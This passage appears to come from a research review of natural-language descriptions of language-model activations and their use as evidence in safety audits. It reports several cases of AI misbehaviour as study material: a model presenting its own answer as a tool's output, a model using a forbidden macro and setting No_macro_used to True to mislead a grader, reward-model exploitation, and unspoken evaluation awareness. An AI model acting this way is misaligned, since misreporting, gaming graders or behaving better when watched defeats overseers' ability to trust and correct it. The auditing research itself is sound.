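Suppose again that the true activation points right, (1, 0), and that left, up and down were just as likely beforehand. The noisy copy, rescaled to undo the shrinking by a_t, is at (0.55, 0.5), almost as close to up as to right. With a noise level of 0.6, the probabilities are 51% for right, 44% for up and about 5% for the other two combined. The best estimate is (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out up and down, which raises the probability of right to 96%, moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to 0.008. The description now earns a reward because it adds information that the noisy copy lacks.

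The full reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = ln(a_t²/b_t²) runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost no noise). With an ideal reconstructor, "horizontal" scores about 0.69 nats higher than an uninformative description. This difference is one bit, equal to the total information in the word.

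The next table compares Flow-NLA with the ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same target models. Usefulness is the average of scores on three tasks: classifying the source text, picking its true continuation and predicting the model's behaviour.

| Target model | Method | Assertion risk | Usefulness | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary NLA | 83.7% | 84.1 | 1.63 |
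| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 83.3 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary NLA | 77.8% | 87.6 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 88.3 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary NLA | 81.3% | 82.4 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 81.1 | 0.75 |

The descriptions were about as useful and noticeably cleaner, but the source text still did not support most of their claims. The score for predicting Apertus's behaviour fell the most, from 73.6 to 69.6. During training, Flow-NLA's assertion risk stayed close to or below its level at the start of reinforcement. Flow-NLA mostly prevented reinforcement from making the descriptions worse, but corrected little of what the verbaliser had learned from the summaries.

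The theory behind Flow-NLA predicts that descriptions will carry more information about the activation, but it doesn't explain why false claims became rarer. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still reinforce unsupported wording. They also caution that the runs differed in other ways, so the objective may not account for the whole improvement. They considered adding supervision from the source text, but thought it would bias descriptions away from what can be extracted from the activation alone. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims for too long, their descriptions became vague.

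Flow-NLA is harder to train than an ordinary NLA. At first, Lek and colleagues used one randomly chosen noise level for each reward. When that level was low, the reconstructor could read the activation from the noisy copy, so a wrong description scored almost as well as the right one. They also had to score descriptions with a slowly updated average of the reconstructor, because the reconstructor and verbaliser were both changing.

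### When every sample earns the same reward

A reconstruction reward discourages template collapse, but other kinds of reinforcement learning can cause it. Wang and colleagues explain how this happened to the agents they trained. For each prompt x, the training algorithm samples G attempts and compares each reward with the group's average:

A_g = R_g − R̄

It then makes attempts with a positive A_g more probable and those with a negative A_g less probable:

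g_task = (1/G) Σ A_g ∇ log π(τ_g | x)

Here τ_g is an attempt, π is the model's probability of producing it, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the model's weights. If all the attempts fail equally badly, every A_g is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. More generally, the size of g_task is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards.

Training usually also includes regularisation, which limits how the model changes. A KL penalty keeps its word probabilities close to those of a reference model, and an entropy bonus keeps them from becoming too concentrated. Neither depends on the reward, so both stay at full strength when the attempts at a prompt score alike. If this happens on most prompts, regularisation dominates the updates and the differences between the model's responses to different prompts shrink. The entropy bonus can keep the wording varied,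 which hides the collapse.

Wang and colleagues call this a low signal-to-noise ratio. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the task gradient grew with the variance, while the regularisation gradient stayed the same. They also ranked Sokoban prompts by reward variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. The success rate fell from 21.1% with the highest-variance quarter to 11.0% with the lowest, and the mutual-information score fell from 0.95 to 0.73. They describe both declines as steady, but success was slightly lower with the third quarter (10.7%) than with the last.

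The remedy is to skip prompts from which the model learns little. At each step, Wang and colleagues rank the prompts by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for, say, 90% of the total variance. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. In another set of Sokoban runs, training steps took 26% to 41% less time because each update used fewer attempts.

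Filtering helps only if high variance reflects real differences in quality. On FrozenLake, a navigation game with slippery ice, filtering lost its advantage when the researchers made the outcomes of moves almost entirely random. It also lowered performance by 5 points in a FrozenLake run where the prompts had similar variances, because the filter discarded useful data. Success and input dependence don't always improve together. When the researchers kept every prompt but trained on only half of the attempts, success rose to 16.8% while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

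Applying this account to NLAs is an inference, because Wang and colleagues did not study verbalisers. The training is similar in that the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, the algorithm compares their rewards, and a KL penalty limits how far the verbaliser moves from its starting version. But that starting version already describes activations well enough to reach an FVE of 0.3 or 0.4. A dominant KL penalty would probably keep the verbaliser near that level rather than push it towards a single template.

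GRPO, the algorithm used for the open-model NLAs, may also behave differently when rewards are nearly equal. Its standard form divides each A_g by the group's standard deviation, so small differences in reward can affect training as much as large ones. The verbaliser would then learn from incidental differences in wording instead of learning nothing. In that case, weak rewards would more plausibly explain NLAs' false claims than they would explain template collapse, because a single claim changes the reconstruction error so little.

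A developer could test filtering on an NLA with little extra work, since training already produces several scored descriptions of each activation. The developer would keep the activations whose descriptions differ most in reward, then check the effect on hard-negative separation and assertion risk. However, the filter might select activations for which the wording makes a large difference to the reward, as on the randomised FrozenLake.

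### Training the target model instead

A better reward can't help a verbaliser report information that isn't readable from the activation. Dingeto therefore trains the target model with a method called RECAP, which makes chosen content easier to decode from the activations, so that a linear probe can check whether a description of that content is true.

In a small artificial setting, the share of the chosen content that a probe could check rose from 37% to 100%, and the verbalisers' individual claims were faithful. On Pythia-160M, a probe could decode the chosen content after this training. A new verbaliser also stated it truthfully, which almost never happened in the control. By contrast, Dingeto found that training verbalisers to pass the reconstruction test led to "collapse or proxy gaming", meaning they learned to satisfy the test without becoming faithful.

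Like any method that relies on probes, RECAP covers only content that somebody chose in advance. It also requires permission to retrain the target model, which an outside auditor may not have. The retrained model may not represent things as the original did, so a true description of the retrained model is only indirect evidence about the original. Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, and a large model might be harder to train this way without affecting its other abilities.

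### Support in the text and fidelity to the model

These methods aim at different things, and each could meet its own target and still mislead a reader.

| Change | What it optimises | How it could succeed and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AVPO | Agreement with the source text | It returns the text and reveals nothing about what the model did with it |
| New oracle questions | Correct answers about the model's later reasoning | The oracle predicts the reasoning from the text, or the written reasoning isn't the real cause of the behaviour |
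| Flow-NLA | Information about the activation | False words identify the activation well |
| Variance filtering | Updates from inputs whose samples differ in reward | The reward itself favours false descriptions |
| RECAP | Readability of chosen content | The content is readable, but the model doesn't use it |

The difference matters most for claims about the model's own processing. In the Claude Opus 4.6 case, a perfect AVPO inverter would have omitted the early references to Russian because the source text didn't support them. A reward for source support would have trained an NLA to omit them too. The descriptions would have had a lower assertion risk but been less useful to the people investigating the fault.

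Flow-NLA's reward doesn't use the source text, so it could preserve such references. But the improvement Lek and colleagues report is in source support, a score that excludes claims about hidden computation. It therefore can't show whether Flow-NLA's claims about a model's plans or reasons are more accurate than an ordinary NLA's. Testing that would require giving both verbalisers the same activations from models with known secrets or planted faults, and counting how often each reports a secret or fault when it is present and when it is absent.

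## Using a description as evidence in an audit

An auditor can also judge how strong a single description is as evidence by counting how often the verbaliser reports a fault when it is present and when it is absent. Suppose a description contains the words "this is a safety evaluation", and the auditor wants to know whether the target model suspects a test. The description is evidence of suspicion only to the extent that the verbaliser is more likely to write those words when the model suspects a test than when it doesn't.

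### How far one description should move a belief

Take some invented numbers. Before reading the description, the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model suspects a test. The verbaliser mentions an evaluation in 60% of cases where the model suspects one and in 5% of cases where it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after reading the description is

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.57

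Now suppose the verbaliser has nearly collapsed, and mentions evaluations in 50% of the cases where the model suspects nothing. The same words then give

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.12

A description from a nearly collapsed verbaliser gives the auditor almost no evidence, even if it is identical to one from a good verbaliser. The two verbalisers differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how often a verbaliser produces the description when it is true divided by how often it does so when it is false. The ratio is 12 for the good verbaliser and 1.2 for the nearly collapsed one. Fluency doesn't change either ratio. It would matter only if the verbaliser wrote more fluently when it was right, and an auditor would have to show that separately.

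An auditor can estimate the 5% from control inputs and the 60% from models with planted secrets. Both rates should come from transcripts like the one under investigation. If a prompt begins "Question 14 of the chemistry exam", the verbaliser may well mention an exam whether or not the model suspects a test. The auditor has already read the prompt, so treating the description as new evidence would count the same words twice. The description's value as evidence depends on how much it adds to the transcript.

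### How far people trust fluent explanations

Experiments on ordinary chatbots suggest that readers give weight to fluency. In the first of two studies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and in 9 of those 13 the participant submitted the wrong answer. Participants' average confidence in these wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the correct answers they accepted. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on its answer.

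Those numbers are small, and the researchers used them mainly to design a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when Theta gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

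*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 crowdworkers could open the documents behind the AI's verdict. They overwhelmingly rated these documents as the most useful source of information, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. Participants who reported relying more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who reported relying on it less tended to use the documents. This association doesn't show that reading explanations caused the reliance.

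Neither experiment used descriptions of activations, but the finding about contradictions raises a concern about audit reports. Raw NLA descriptions often contradict themselves, as when one gives a man three different real names, which probably makes readers cautious. An auditor who quotes only the one coherent sentence hides those contradictions from readers of the report.

### Two cases from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

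The pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is the best case for using descriptions, because the auditors also gathered other kinds of evidence. Anthropic reported the audit in the model's system card, its report on how the model was tested. The system card calls the verbaliser an activation oracle, although the verbaliser wrote 256 tokens of free text about each activation rather than answering questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the same verbaliser an NLA in their later account of the audit.

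The Russian reply was to a distressed user who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. At "next", the description included the phrase "the text opens with Russian", and at "sitting", it described the message as "broken English, likely translated from Russian".

The descriptions mentioned translation as well as Russian, which pointed towards training data with translated prompts. References to Russian alone would have suggested that the model had guessed the user's nationality. A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at "next", so the Russian content was in the activation and the verbaliser had not simply made it up. The near-absence of references to other languages gave a rough false positive rate, and the faulty training data confirmed that the suspected defect existed. Training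 a model without the faulty pairs would most directly test whether they caused the switching.

In the rigged-tool case, the model reported its own answer of 491 as though the tool had produced it. On the token after "491", one description read "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Taken alone, this description could have led the auditors to conclude wrongly that the model had set out to deceive the user.

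The attribution graph supported a more innocent explanation, in which the model relied mainly on the answer it had worked out while reading the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the references to deception appeared only once the model had reached the misreported answer. Anthropic concluded that the model noticed the report was misleading only after giving its answer. The sentence about a deceptive response could appear whether the model planned to deceive or noticed the discrepancy too late, so it does little to distinguish the two.

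Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message, which produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This suggests that the model recognised its report as false. Users question correct answers too, so the evidence would be stronger if the auditors had generated replies to a truthful report for comparison and counted how often those expressed doubt.

The two accounts differ on how much the descriptions contributed to this case. In the system card, features for bugs and deception prompted the investigation, the attribution graph revealed the mechanism, and the descriptions corroborated what happened afterwards. In the later paper, the descriptions suggested the mechanism and the graph confirmed it. If the system card gives the actual order, the descriptions added less than the later paper implies.

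People might also have thought of these explanations without a verbaliser. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described four behaviours from the NLA paper, but not their causes, to two older Claude models whose training data ended before that paper appeared. Each model listed its five best guesses at the cause, and did so ten times for each behaviour. The table shows how many of the ten lists contained the cause reported in the NLA paper.

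| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreporting a tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme ahead | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a memorised wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The researchers knew the causes when they described the behaviours, so their wording may have contained hints. A list of five guesses also doesn't show which one is right. In the language-switching case, the descriptions supported one guess over the others because the references to Russian began so early. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using verbalisers to generate ideas than against using them to choose between ideas.

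### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Auditors want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it might behave better if it does. A model can suspect a test without writing that it does, and no one can observe its beliefs directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that should affect the suspicion and checked whether descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations changed too.

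For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies, generated a description of the activations at each one, and had a language model grade whether each description indicated awareness of an evaluation. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged any of its 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

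| What the researchers changed | Effect on the share of transcripts flagged | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation transcripts instead of real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for coding transcripts from real use | The texts also differ in topic and format |
| Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test | Rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations | The verbaliser may be reading the added vector |
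| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise | The rewriting removes exam formatting |

On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned a test in its written replies. The three results are stronger together because steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so the objection about formatting doesn't apply to it. But the steering vector came from comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that didn't. The experiment shows that the verbaliser can report this content when researchers add it, but not that an unaltered model holds the belief.

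The rule that one flag is enough makes the result very sensitive to small errors. If a description has a probability *q* of drawing a false flag, and errors are independent, the probability that a transcript draws at least one is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

An error rate of 0.1% per description would falsely flag about 5% of transcripts, and a rate of 1% would falsely flag about 39%. The 97% agreement is not enough to determine which rate is closer to the true one. If the 3% of disagreements were all false flags and the same rate applied everywhere, 78% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged by mistake. The grader flagged only 2 of 50 coding transcripts, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.08% per description if both flags were false. Both transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the verbaliser may have described the topic correctly.

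Two out of 50 is too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with 6% of its transcripts flagged can't be distinguished from that background. The coding transcripts may also be too easy a comparison. The hardest part of the grading was separating descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe the task's format. In the researchers' examples, "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" counted as aware (MMLU is a well-known set of exam questions for language models), but "Deliberate pedagogical Nigerian exam answer in progress" didn't. Such borderline cases will be much more common in exam questions than in coding sessions, so real exam questions pasted in by students would give a better estimate of the false positive rate.

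Sampling too few tokens can also make an audit miss awareness. If only 1% of the tokens in a reply show awareness, 50 random tokens will include at least one of them about 39% of the time, even with a perfect verbaliser and grader. This probably explains part of why, in a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed its suspicions less often than the model wrote about them. But descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either, so sampling can't be the only reason.

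Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. The probability that the model was aware in a flagged transcript also depends on the prior probability of awareness. Suppose the method flags 30% of aware transcripts (an invented figure) and 4% of unaware ones. A flag then raises a prior of 5% to 28% and a prior of 50% to 88%. The higher prior may be more realistic for Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's statement that other analysis suggested the model could often tell evaluations from real use without saying so.

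### What descriptions add to the transcript

Verbalisers have performed well in audits of models with planted faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this version to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. The Haiku model's training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The agent had to discover that the model had learned that it was exploiting documented flaws.

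Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing the training data, but those with a sparse autoencoder could not do it reliably. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one containing chocolate, and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to known biases in reward models. However, the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, and descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not their link to reward models.

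Planted faults may be unusually easy to detect because they add content to the activations that does not come from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to test behaviours that nobody planted. The system samples 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and an investigating model picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt, samples again and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

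In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The original names had evidently caused the mistake.

The researchers turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would substantially change the behaviour. They count a claim as true if the rate of the behaviour moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. A predicting model reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also make up to five calls to an interpretability tool, and each call to the NLA returns descriptions of up to 32 tokens. The table gives the AUC for three predicting models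 on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA considerably worsened Gemini's. Giving Opus 4.8 more calls, more tokens, or every description of a short transcript at once made no difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, without success. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar.

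The descriptions did affect the predictions. With the NLA descriptions, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

In one misleading case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video platform Twitch. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default value for a different tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions at that point mentioned generating examples of famous streamers. The predictor had given the right answer without the descriptions, but with them it wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter.

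In a further analysis, a typical description contributed little. A judge model looked for hints in the NLA descriptions that the edited feature drove the behaviour. It found at least one for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. By itself, finding a hint would raise a probability of 50% to 61%. But the hints mostly repeated what the transcript already showed, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved the AUC by 0.001. Only 3 of 479 true claims had a description that explicitly stated the causal link.

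CHIVE tests only one use of descriptions, which is predicting the result of an edited prompt. The behaviours it covers are fairly simple, and anyone who can query the model could run the edited prompt instead. Auditors usually turn to a verbaliser when they can't run such an experiment, often to find out what a model believed rather than what caused its behaviour. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues argue that claims about belief often imply a causal claim. For example, a report that a model "viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have refrained from a bypass it thought illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than "suggestive evidence".

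They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a variable called No_macro_used with the value True. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. Anyone reading the script would suspect this too, so it is hard to say how much the descriptions added.

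### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Verbalisers might be more useful for reasoning that never appears in a transcript. A model that answers immediately has to do all its working in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers. To test whether descriptions reveal this working, researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B about 900 school competition problems and required immediate answers. The released NLAs described the activation at the last token before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions for methods, intermediate values and coherent reasoning.

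When Gemma correctly gave the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Few descriptions were this coherent, and even here the test couldn't rule out that the verbaliser had recovered only the problem and the answer and made up the steps between them.

Wrong answers are more revealing than correct ones, because the correct method doesn't lead to them. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers, and the description clearly identified a plausible mistake for only two. One problem asked for the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers corrected this part of the description and steered Gemma along the difference between the vectors reconstructed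 from the two versions, it answered 6.

Two comparisons make this much less persuasive. Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, without a description. The researchers also tried steering on 65 problems where a description seemed to contain an error they could edit. Vectors made from the problem's own description corrected 11 answers, and vectors taken from a different problem corrected 10, so success on any one problem is weak evidence that the description had found the cause of the mistake.

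### What to report beside a quoted description

A reader can't estimate a likelihood ratio from a quotation alone, so an auditor who quotes a description should report five things with it. The entries in the second column are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Samples drawn | 20 descriptions, one for each of 20 tokens in the reply |
| Selection rule | Random tokens, fixed in advance; the quotation is the only description that mentions a test |
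| Control outputs | The average activation and 50 similar transcripts from real use, described with the same prompt and settings |
| Base rate | 5% of descriptions of the similar transcripts mention a test |
| Independent check | A more realistic version of the prompt, which left the model's behaviour unchanged |

The first two items can change a quotation from evidence for a claim into evidence against it. The verbaliser discussed earlier mentions an evaluation in 60% of descriptions when the model suspects one and 5% when it doesn't. If the descriptions are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty mentions an evaluation when the model suspects nothing. A reader who learns only that the auditor found such a description should therefore raise a prior of 10% to about 15%, not 57%. If the reader also learns that it was the only one of the twenty, the probability should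 fall almost to zero, because about twelve would be expected if the model suspected an evaluation.

Descriptions of neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the auditor should also say how far apart the tokens were. The base rate has to come from transcripts that resemble the audited one, because coding sessions are a poor comparison for exam questions. If no similar transcripts exist, the auditor should say that the base rate is unknown and present the description as a lead to follow up.

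The independent check should suit the kind of claim being tested. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder feature can support a claim about what the activation contains, but a claim about why the model acted as it did needs an intervention. More samples from the same verbaliser don't count as an independent check, even if they agree, because they are prone to the same errors. The auditor should also record what the transcript alone suggests, preferably by asking somebody who hasn't seen the descriptions to explain the behaviour from it.
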